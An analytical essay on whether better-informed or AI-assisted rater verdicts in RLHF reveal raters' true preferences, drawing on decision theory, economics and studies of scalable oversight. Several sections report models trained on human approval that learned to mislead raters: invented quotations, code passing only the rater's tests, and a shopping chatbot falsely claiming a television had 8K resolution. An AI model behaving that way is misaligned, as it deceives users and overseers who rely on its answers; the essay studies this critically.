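# Whether informed or assisted rater verdicts can serve as the gold standard for true preferences

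## Naive, informed and assisted verdicts, and why a standard is wanted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Developers apply it to a language model that has already learned to predict text, to make the model more likely to give answers people like. These people, called raters, usually see two answers to the same request and say which is better. They often have only a few minutes for each pair and no special knowledge of the subject, and some of the answers they prefer are wrong.

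A common remedy is to give raters more information or help and, if they change their verdict, to count the original as a mistake. This assumes that the better-informed verdict is correct, which needs an argument.

A rater compares two summaries of a lease she has not read. The lease requires two months' notice to move out. She picks Summary A, which is friendly but says one month is enough, over Summary B, which is dry but gives the correct notice period.

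### How a choice becomes a trained model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe how RLHF works. Developers first collect human evaluations of a model's outputs. They then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those evaluations so that it can score new answers without a person. Finally, they adjust the language model through many rounds of trial and error until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly.

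The usual reward model rests on a simple assumption about choices. The chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If seven of ten raters choose Summary A, the score gap that best fits their choices is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in A's favour. That number doesn't show why the seven chose A. Three may have liked the tone, while four believed the figure of one month. A language model trained against such scores will move towards whatever the winning answers had in common, which might be friendliness, short notice periods, or both.

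### Why it matters whether the label was a mistake

Suppose a model trained this way keeps telling tenants that one month is enough. To fix it, a developer has to find out where the fault arose.

Perhaps the raters wanted such answers. People who judge lease summaries all day, with no lease of their own at stake, may care about a pleasant read and hardly at all about the notice period. If so, showing them the clause would not change their choice. The developer would have to recruit other raters, change the instructions, or decide that the model should not give raters what they want on this point.

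Perhaps the raters wanted a summary that a tenant could rely on and mistakenly thought A was one. In that case, giving them the text of the lease, more time, or a fact-checking tool may change their labels and therefore the model trained on them.

It is also possible that the labels were sound and the training went too far. A reward model only approximates raters' judgments, so a language model trained hard enough against it can produce answers that score well but that no rater would choose. Wen and colleagues list an earlier case, in which a model trained against a reward model built from upvotes on the question-and-answer network StackExchange produced long responses of lower quality. Better-informed raters would not fix this, because the raters' verdicts did not cause it. The developer has to improve the reward model or limit the training against it.

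Overtraining of this kind is the easiest of these faults to detect, because the developer can have people judge the trained model's answers and see whether they reject them. Wen and colleagues did something close to this with reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. After RLHF, people approved of the model's answers more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. People themselves approved of wrong answers, so faults in the reward model cannot fully explain the result.

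In that experiment, a vote for a wrong answer was almost by definition an error rather than a sign that the rater wanted that answer, because the researchers asked which answers were correct, paid more for correct verdicts, and had an answer key. The lease rater had to say which summary was better, a looser question that the lease only partly answers.

### Three kinds of verdict

A naive verdict is a judgment a rater makes with the time and information raters ordinarily have. For example, the rater chose Summary A after two minutes, without reading the lease.

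An informed verdict is one she makes with more time, evidence or expertise, or with knowledge of how things turned out. For example, she might judge again with the termination clause in front of her, or as a tenant who relied on A, moved out after a month and was then billed for the second month.

A verdict is assisted when the rater makes it with help from a critique, a debate, an explanation or a suggested label, often written by an AI system. A critique that quotes the termination clause makes her verdict informed as well as assisted. A bare message that B is the better summary makes it only assisted, because she learns which summary the system's output favours but nothing about the lease. If the critique is false, she has more to read and understands the facts less well.

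When information or help changes which answer a rater prefers, the change is called a reversal. The gold standard is the verdict that researchers treat as correct and score the others against. They hope it captures her true preference, meaning what she really wants from an answer, if that exists apart from what she says when asked. Some doubt that it always does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), for instance, describes preferences as constructed from values, norms and reasons.

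### The same rater later, or a different rater

Two quite different comparisons go under the description "informed against uninformed", and writers often run them together.

One study design compares each person's verdicts before and after assistance. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone and stated a probability, then questioned a language model about the problem and could revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71, still below the 0.75 the model reached alone. With both verdicts from every person on every question, the researchers could see whose judgement changed and in which direction.

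The other comparison is between an ordinary rater's verdict and someone else's. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, raters had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the correct answer to each question came from three to five other people who had read without a time limit. The paper's term "oracle reward", meaning what developers truly want a model to optimise, also refers to verdicts of this second kind, typically from experts with no time limit.

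In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, ten separate groups of raters checked whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate, with different kinds of AI help or none. On the 280 sentences where the AI's own confidence was lowest, raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and raters who saw search results and selected evidence were right 73.3% of the time. The study counted a verdict as right if it matched a "golden" label from another set of people, whom the paper describes as high-quality raters. Nobody in this part of the study judged the same sentence both with and without help, so the figures don't show whether help led any rater to reverse a verdict.

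This may not matter much for a question of fact, such as whether a sentence about a treaty is accurate, because anyone careful enough can determine the answer. It matters a good deal for the lease. If the rater reads the clause and switches to B, the most likely explanation is that the clause changed her mind, although she may also have grown tired of A's cheerfulness on second reading. If a housing lawyer picks B, she may have done so because two months is correct, or because lawyers like dry prose. The lawyer has different knowledge from the rater and may well have different preferences too, so her disagreement is weaker evidence than the rater's own switch that the rater's first choice was a mistake by the rater's own standards.

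### How the informed verdict became the standard

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) is an early and explicit statement of the idea in AI safety. Irving and Askell wanted to teach AI systems human values by asking people many questions, but they did not expect reliable answers. Direct answers would mostly reflect fast, heuristic judgment. People might also lack the necessary knowledge, or the question might need more computation than a human can manage, or the correct answer might depend on the customs of a particular community. Irving and Askell still believed that a right answer exists in such cases. They imagined a person who has help avoiding her biases, access to all the knowledge in the world and as long as she likes to think. Alignment could then be defined by the answer she gives in that condition, which they called "reflective equilibrium", borrowing the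 term from philosophy.

Irving and Askell themselves thought it unclear whether their definition makes sense for actual human beings. They cited the economist Robert Sugden, who rejects the idea that a person is a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. Nobody can carry out the thought experiment, either. In practice they recommended debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge chooses between them. Her verdict is an assisted one because she reaches it in light of the arguments. To find out whether debate works, they advised researchers to begin with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. This gave the field something to measure, but the first measurements would mostly be about facts rather than the values the definition was meant to cover.

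A year later, Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, listed six things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, her informed preferences, her interests, and values. An informed preference is what she would want the system to do if she were rational and informed. Aiming at it would avoid many errors that come from ignorance and poor reasoning, and might come closer to what people really want. Gabriel saw two problems. First, developers cannot observe informed preferences, so they have to apply a "corrective lens" to the preferences people actually show and decide what it should correct. Second, a fully informed person can still want to harm herself or others. Gabriel was not advocating informed preferences as the target; he preferred alignment with principles that people could endorse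 despite their moral disagreements.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses his list and reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (scaled down to fit poor circumstances). Of these faults, being misinformed is the one that information clearly fixes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) says methods that infer what people want from their behaviour while trying to correct for their cognitive biases might count as attempts to recover informed preferences.

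The experimental method came from Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Her proposal, "sandwiching", needs a model that is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another. In her medical example, non-clinicians try to get reliable advice from a language model using any method they can devise except consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Clinicians judge the results only at the end. If a technique lets the non-experts match the experts, there is some reason to trust it later, when models are better than any expert and no one can check their work. A commenter on the post objected that people cannot reliably evaluate outcomes, and that a system that succeeds by human feedback may only look good to its supervisors. Having experts judge the results answers this objection only to the extent that the experts' own judgment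 is sound.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to try it, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their participants answered questions with and without a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about short stories that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
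|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, and the result encouraged much later work. The experiment was small, and its designers described it as a relaxed version of the method. The final analysis had four participants per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth participant who did too well unaided. Participants saw the right answer after each question. They answered different questions with and without the model, so the study measures an average gain but, again, not reversals. An existing answer key took the place of experts. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn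 were less often right. They suspect that part of the gain came from participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

The method is now routine, and the standard varies with the task. In 2025 Jain and colleagues used their golden labels for accuracy to score people, an AI rater and combinations of the two on 1,918 sentences. They treat human preferences separately, as questions on which people are more accurate than AI by definition. That may be true, but it doesn't help us choose between the lease rater's verdicts before and after she reads the clause.

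*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to finding out what a person wants from a piece of software. Its system interviews a non-expert through small multiple-choice questions and then writes the requirements for a website. The share of the user's requirements that the document met rose from 36% after ordinary conversation to 55% after the interview with one model, and from 57% to 62% with another. To compute these shares, the researchers had to fix what the user wanted beforehand. They reconstructed requirement documents from real websites, treated each document as the user's true intent, and in the main experiments had a language model play the user with that document as its brief. The score therefore measures how well the interview recovers a wish that is already complete and written down, and the same method could not be used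 with a real client who has not yet decided what she wants.

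## The argument that a better-informed verdict shows what the rater wants

Suppose the lease rater reads the termination clause and switches from Summary A to Summary B. It is natural to conclude that her first choice was a mistake. The switch alone doesn't establish that, however. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The rater has a preference before anyone asks her.
2. Once informed, she applies it without serious biases of her own.
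3. Help moves her only through the evidence it supplies.
4. The preference itself stays the same.

So where her naive and informed verdicts differ, the naive one was a mistake.

Each premise rules out another explanation of the switch. If she had no view on what makes a good lease summary until someone asked, her first verdict could not have been wrong about what she wanted. If the clause alarmed her so much that she thought only about notice periods, her second verdict may be the worse one. She may also have deferred to a confident message in favour of B without learning anything about the lease. Or an hour with legal documents may have changed what she wants from a summary, in which case A could have suited her well beforehand.

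If none of this happened, only her beliefs about the lease can have changed, and her first choice rested on a false belief. The argument appeals to developers because it applies the rater's own standard, so they can overrule her first choice without claiming to know better than she does what she should want.

### Fixed values and changing beliefs

Decision theory offers a simple way to make the argument precise. Let v(x, s) be how much the rater values answer x if the facts are s, and let p(s) be how likely she thinks those facts are. The expected value of an answer is then

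EV(x) = Σ p(s) · v(x, s)

where the sum runs over all the ways the facts might be. Information changes p and leaves v alone.

In the lease example, suppose the rater values a correct notice period at 10 points and A's friendly tone at 3. She assumes one of the two summaries has the period right, and she is 90% sure it is A.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Before she reads the lease | 0.9 × 10 + 3 = 12 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
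| After she reads the lease | 0 × 10 + 3 = 3 | 1 × 10 = 10 |

Her values are the same in both rows. A was the sensible choice given what she believed, but it would have left her 7 points worse off. The model shows the size and direction of her mistake, and that it came from her beliefs rather than from how she chose.

A bare vote also reveals little in this example. She prefers A whenever she thinks its chance of being right is above 35%. At 40%, she thinks A is probably wrong but still picks it, by 7 points to 6, because she likes its tone. If the tone were worth 12 points to her instead of 3, she would still pick A after reading the clause, and she would be right to by her own standards.

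The argument is weaker when the information doesn't settle the question. Suppose she never opens the lease and relies on a fact-checking tool that is right 80% of the time, whichever summary is correct. The tool flags A as wrong. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in A should fall from 90% to about 69%, and A still wins, by 9.9 to 3.1. A single warning would justify a switch only if the tool were right at least about 94% of the time. If she switches anyway, she ends up with the better summary, but she has trusted the tool more than its accuracy justifies, and doing so again may leave her with the worse one.

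Even if the tool is right 95% of the time, its warning only just justifies switching from A. Because she had good reason to trust A in the first place, A will turn out to have been right in about 32% of the cases where she gets such a warning, and in those cases her better-informed verdict is wrong. So unless the new information settles the matter, as the text of the lease does, a reversal shows at most that her first choice looks worse on the evidence she now has.

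A different rater could make the same switch with no change of belief. Say she knew all along that A had the notice period wrong. A correct period is worth only 2 points to her and a friendly tone 3, so she picks A. She then reads a critique that dwells on tenants who lost their deposits, which raises the value she puts on a correct period to 10, and she picks B. Someone who sees only the votes couldn't tell the two raters apart, but this rater's first vote was not a mistake by the values she held when she cast it.

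Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build a training method on the version with fixed values. They represent a user's preferences as a single quantity, θ, and define two ways of valuing a conversation with an AI system. The foresight value is how well the user expects things to go, given θ and what she believes after the conversation. The hindsight value uses the same θ but replaces her beliefs with the predictions of a "world model", a system that simulates what would happen next and never sees the conversation. An AI system can raise the foresight value, but not the hindsight value, by making the user too optimistic. Liang and colleagues therefore show evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

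They also prove that ratings improve as evaluators see further ahead. If an evaluator sees N steps of what follows, the steps she doesn't see can shift her comparison of two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the rate at which later rewards count for less, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible at any step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range over one point, the limit is 9 points at N = 0, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. With enough hindsight, her choices become practically the same as those of someone who sees everything.

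The proof assumes an evaluator with one fixed preference whose choices follow the reward-model formula given earlier. This is reasonable for a theorem, but it means the proof can't support the premises that the preference exists beforehand, doesn't change, and is free of further bias. If those premises hold, longer hindsight helps.

### Shoppers who learn what they bought

The most direct evidence for the argument comes from an experiment by Liang and colleagues with 200 people recruited online. Each participant shopped in an imaginary store for one item, such as a television, that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The store's listing hid the features, so participants had to ask a chatbot about them. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could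 keep the item or return it.

Half the participants used a chatbot that had been rewarded in training for good ratings at the end of the conversation, and the other half used one rewarded for good ratings after a simulated outcome. "True utility" in the table below is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

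| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before anyone knew the outcome, the two chatbots looked equally good. Afterwards, ratings of the first fell by more than a point, while ratings of the second barely changed. The same people gave both ratings, so the drop can't be due to differences between groups of raters. The drop may understate how misled buyers felt, because the averages include people who bought nothing and so learned nothing new.

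Conversations from the simulations show why the early ratings were high. In one, a shopper wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommends a $1,010 set and says it has 8K, although the product data don't specify its resolution. The shopper believes this and buys the set. The case closely resembles the lease example, and the shopper's choice reflects a false belief rather than a preference for the wrong product.

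Both chatbots learned from a language model playing the customer, not from people. Separately, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority chose the same store as the language model every time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the simulated customer's choices seem to have been typical. The effect was larger still in simulated shopping. After training on immediate ratings, one model reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility was −0.71. After training with partial hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

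The experiment is good evidence that false beliefs can produce high ratings and that correcting them lowers the ratings. It is much weaker evidence about what people want, because the researchers assigned those preferences in advance. A participant told to find an 8K television had the same preference before and after she gave her rating, because her instructions fixed it. A real buyer might want 8K at first and stop caring after learning that hardly any films come in that format, or might never have thought about resolution until the chatbot brought it up, but the study included nobody in either position.

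Hindsight can also omit relevant facts. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a simulated shopper needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight tells her that only a $950 machine has them, and she buys it, although a $770 machine has them too. She later learns that her dishwasher does have adjustable racks, but nobody tells her about the cheaper one. She therefore has no reason to complain, and her better-informed verdict on the advice is still wrong.

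Ratings given after the event can also mislead for more general reasons. In *Behavioral Public Economics*, a survey of how economists judge policies when people don't always choose well, Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) point out that someone who acts and lives with the result doesn't experience the other possible outcomes or how likely they were. A tenant who relies on Summary A and moves out after a month will think A was a fine summary if her landlord is forgiving. People also tend to rate a sound decision lower if it turned out badly, which psychologists call outcome bias.

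People also don't always choose what would satisfy them most. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine a forgetful vegan who cooks her vegetables in olive oil, although she thinks they taste better in butter. If she used butter, she would forget that she had, enjoy the meal more, and rate it higher afterwards. She knows all this and still chooses the oil, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. Satisfaction after the fact is probably a decent guide for a television that has to meet a single requirement, but it may be a poor one for an answer that someone wants to be honest even when the truth is unwelcome.

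### Wrong answers that pass inspection

The experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, described earlier, shows how wrong hurried raters can be. The most relevant figure is the false positive rate, which is how often raters approved a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues computed it on questions the language model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the number of wrong answers can't explain the result.

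| Task and source of the training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters of reading answers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after the training, and raters of programs spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds against 540), so lack of effort doesn't seem to be the cause. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training than before it, so the averages weren't produced by a few gullible people.

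Training had changed the answers themselves. On the reading task, the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen quotations that raters found convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of those in the answer key. The untrained model's wrong program for the same problem failed the rater's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the answer key.

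Wen and colleagues also trained a model directly on correctness. Its answers improved, and the false positive rate rose far less. This fits the idea that errors in the reward, whether from raters or a substitute for raters, steer a model towards answers that merely look right.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious criticisms of the reading results. They examined the code and found that the language model usually saw only the opening of each story during training. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the examples left out what the model needed to answer the question. The reward models saw none of the story. Under those conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly and can learn little beyond how to sound correct.

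Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed close to 50% in the original training. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference in accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original result.

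*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They explained that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and noted that many developers shorten inputs because they lack computing power. The first defence is only partly convincing, because the raters in their own evaluation had the passage, though only for three minutes.

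The dispute matters less for the argument about informed verdicts than it may seem. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and they don't deny that people accepted the wrong answers. Raters with three minutes and a long passage approved about two-thirds of those answers, whatever produced them. It is now unclear how often ordinary RLHF would produce such answers. The programming result is less in doubt. Chandna and colleagues found shortened inputs in roughly 30% of the programming problems too, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

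### Who decided what was correct

We can call a rater's verdict a false positive only if we know the answer was wrong. On the reading task, this knowledge came from the panel of untimed readers, whose answers are themselves informed verdicts. Comparing raters with the answer key therefore meant comparing timed readers with untimed ones and assuming the untimed ones were right.

For reading comprehension the assumption is safe enough, since anyone who doubts the answer key can read the story. It is less safe for a single reader. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of questions and cites an accuracy of 89% for people who answered the hard ones with the text available. For its own experiment, the team kept only questions on which every untimed reader had chosen the keyed answer and called it unambiguous.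 That is good practice for testing a method of supervision, but it means the informed verdicts agree because the researchers selected for agreement. Nobody has filtered the requests that people bring to a chatbot in this way, and two people who read the same lease patiently may still disagree about which summary is better.

Judging programs requires no such panel. People wrote the tests, an average of 34 for each problem, but whether a program passes them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The programming task is therefore the cleanest evidence that a hasty verdict can be wrong, but it is also the task furthest from questions of preference. A tangled program and a tidy one get the same mark if both pass every test, even though someone who has to maintain the code may much prefer the tidy one.

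In the reading experiment, the task-specific reward model learned from judgments that people had made, according to Wen and colleagues, with no time limit. Training against it still produced misleading answers. This at first looks like evidence against informed verdicts, because it seems to suggest that giving raters more time would not help.

The judgments came from the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Judges saw a question, two possible answers and up to 900 words of argument from language models that had the story, but they couldn't read the story themselves. A tool marked which quotations appeared in the story, and judges were supposed to trust only those. In one version, called debate, two models argued for opposing answers. In another, called consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Human judges were right 88% of the time in the debates and 78%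 in the consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers.

These judges had plenty of time and some useful help, but they were poorly informed about the story they needed to judge the answers. The reward model trained on their judgments had even less information, since it received an answer and an argument for it but no story to check the answer against. Its failure is therefore weak evidence of what people conclude when they have read the text, but it does show that a verdict can be slow and careful without being informed.

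Judges were wrong almost twice as often with one advocate (78% accuracy) as with two opposing advocates (88%). This difference bears on the premise that help moves a rater only through evidence. In both versions, judges read transcripts of the same maximum length about the same kind of question and could check quotations. Part of the difference may be that an opponent supplies evidence that a lone advocate leaves out. But when Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments for the lone advocate and had a language model judge them, the model's verdicts became less accurate.

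### The same argument in economics

Economists had this argument before AI researchers did. Bernheim and Taubinsky set out three premises behind economists' usual way of judging whether a policy makes people better off: each person is the best judge of her own well-being, a single coherent and stable preference governs her judgments, and she chooses what that preference ranks highest. If all three hold, an economist can infer what is good for people from what they choose.

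Choices are harder to interpret when people have false beliefs about what they are buying. Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of Norman, who takes a sour apple instead of a pear because he believes the apple is sweet. Some philosophers would say that he prefers the sour apple, since he chose it. An economist would say that he prefers a sweet apple to a pear and is wrong about which kind of apple this is, so his belief needs correcting but his preferences don't.

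Many economists therefore still assume a stable preference and attribute the error to whatever came between it and the choice. When the error comes from mistaken beliefs, they first estimate from people's choices how much people value each outcome and how far their beliefs depart from the real probabilities. Then they keep the values, replace the mistaken probabilities with the real ones, and treat the result as what people truly prefer. This is the same calculation as the step from the first row of the lease table to the second.

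Applied work often uses the choices of buyers who are already informed. Bronnenberg and colleagues (2015) use pharmacists' purchases as the benchmark, and Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) use informed buyers of light bulbs. Pharmacists already know about medicines, so nobody has to ask them what they would want if they did. But they may differ from their customers in income and tastes as well as in knowledge, which is also the problem with having the housing lawyer judge the lease summaries.

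The apple is an easy case because everyone agrees that Norman wanted something sweet. Bernheim and Taubinsky also describe him ordering lunch for a meeting a week away. He may choose a salad if he orders at one o'clock, just after eating, and a sandwich if he orders at four, when he is hungry. One of these choices might be a mistake, but it isn't clear which. Hunger might cloud his judgment, or it might focus his mind on what he will want when lunch arrives. Or neither choice may be a mistake, if he cares about when he orders as well as what he eats. Similarly, a rater who likes one summary when she skims and another when she studies them may want different things from a text she will skim and a text she will study.

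Such cases can't be settled by defining the biased choice as the one that goes against the person's true preference, because economists identify the true preference from the choices that are not biased. Bernheim and Taubinsky call this the circularity trap. A developer falls into it if she counts the naive verdict as mistaken because the informed verdict shows what the rater wants, and then justifies relying on the informed verdict by saying it is the one without the mistake.

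Their solution is to ask whether the person correctly understood her options and their consequences, and to answer with evidence from outside her choices. The termination clause provides that evidence for the notice period. It shows that the rater had a false belief when she picked A, and it would show this even if she read the clause and picked A again. But if she also decides on second reading that A's friendly tone grates on her, nothing in the lease shows that she was wrong to like it the first time.

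## Whether raters have a preference before they are asked

Taken literally, the first premise is false of almost every rater, because she hasn't seen Summary A or Summary B before she is asked to compare them. The argument needs only a weaker premise, that she already cares about qualities such as accuracy and tone, in proportions settled enough to rank the two summaries once she knows the facts. In the lease example, a correct notice period was worth 10 points to her and a friendly tone 3. A developer who overrules her first vote on this basis assumes that those values, or something like them, existed before she was asked.

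### Answers without a view behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues the correlation was low, and many people seemed to answer more or less at random. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude, meaning a response from someone who holds no view on the question. People give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and even well-informed people give them on questions they have never considered. The pattern of answers changes sharply when a survey adds "I don't know" as an option.

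Other people do care about what is at stake but haven't decided how much each consideration counts. When asked, they form a preference from whatever the question draws their attention to, which is called a constructed preference. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out this idea in 1995. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% death rate, although both give the same information.

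In 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a stranger case, now known as preference reversal. In an invented example, one gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 30% chance of $30, so each is worth $9 on average. A person chooses the safer gamble when offered both. But when she considers each gamble alone and names the sum of money she would find equally good, she says $8 for the safer one and $11 for the riskier one. She presumably prefers $11 to $8, so her prices rank the riskier gamble higher, even though she chose the safer one. A common explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

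If she had one ranking of the gambles and reported it, both methods would produce the same ranking. Neither method is obviously the biased one, so we can't use either to determine which gamble she really prefers. AI developers use similar methods. Some ask raters which of two answers is better, and others ask them to score each answer. A rater may well favour A in the comparison but give B the higher score.

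### The same answer, rated again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in data collected for RLHF. They needed cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once, and most preference datasets contain few of these. They found enough in PRISM, where people score chatbots' responses, and PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request to a chatbot is, from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

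By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs. Both PRISM figures can be right only if the less consistent half of the raters supplied a small share of the pairs, so the median is probably based on little data.

Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the inconsistent PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, response and model were all identical. The gaps in these pairs ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers then sorted the pairs by what seemed to have gone wrong.

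| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a polite greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

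It is hard to think of a preference that would explain scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting. The change in score for the reply about Kanye West is easier to explain, because a reader can reasonably find that reply balanced or evasive, and the rater may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. The rater who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the question probably hadn't read the reply.

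Ghafouri and colleagues classified only repeats that were already inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't mean that 57% of all raters or ratings are non-attitudes. The sample is also small, at 44 cases. The researchers assigned the categories by judgment, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. That largely explains why they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They also matched the prompt and response but not the earlier conversation, which might have given a rater some reason to score the same reply differently.

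PluriHarms provides a test that relies less on guessing what raters think. It includes three pairs of requests that differ, in the researchers' judgment, only in wording. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person rated both requests in a pair, her scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to do much the same thing in other technical terms. Perhaps she didn't understand one of the requests, in which case better information might fix that.

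Inconsistency also affected the overall results. Removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out, as random error would.

Verdicts filtered for consistency aren't necessarily correct. A rater who scores nearly every request 100 will be very consistent and will also raise the average, whether or not she has thought about any of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency would produce a better reward model.

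### Preferences that change with the rater's condition

A rater's answers may also depend on how she is when she gives them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long stretches of distressing or stressful work may change what raters reward. They write the chance that a rater in state s prefers answer y to answer y′ as

p_s(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s))

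where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the reward-model formula given earlier, and r(y | s) is how highly she scores y in that state. The reward model never sees s. It learns from an average over whatever states the raters were in.

Suppose raters choose the accurate lease summary, B, 80% of the time when fresh and 30% of the time when worn out, and that half the votes come from each state. B then gets 55% of the votes, which gives it a score advantage of about 0.2. With votes only from fresh raters, the advantage would be about 1.4, and with votes only from worn-out raters, B would be about 0.8 behind. The model learns a slight preference for B that raters have in neither state. Collecting more votes won't fix this if the proportion of worn-out raters stays the same.

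So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer definitions, predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less about people who compare ordinary answers. Even if the effect is real, it could fit the first premise, because a tired rater might have the same preferences as before and apply them badly. But anyone who argues this needs a reason to treat the fresh rater's verdict as the true one. Being fresh probably helps her check a notice period, but it is less clear that it makes her a better judge of whether a joke is funny.

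### What a reversal means if there was no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues represent a rater's underlying preference about an item as 0 or 1 for the two answers, or ∅ if she has no preference. Developers see only her response, which depends on the item and on the conditions under which she gives it. Nobody can tell from one response which of the three values her preference has.

Suppose the lease rater has no preference (∅) when she first sees the summaries, and picks A because she has to pick something. Later she reads the termination clause, thinks about notice periods for the first time, and picks B. She has then constructed a second verdict under new conditions. Her first verdict can't have been a mistake about what she wanted, because she didn't have a preference yet.

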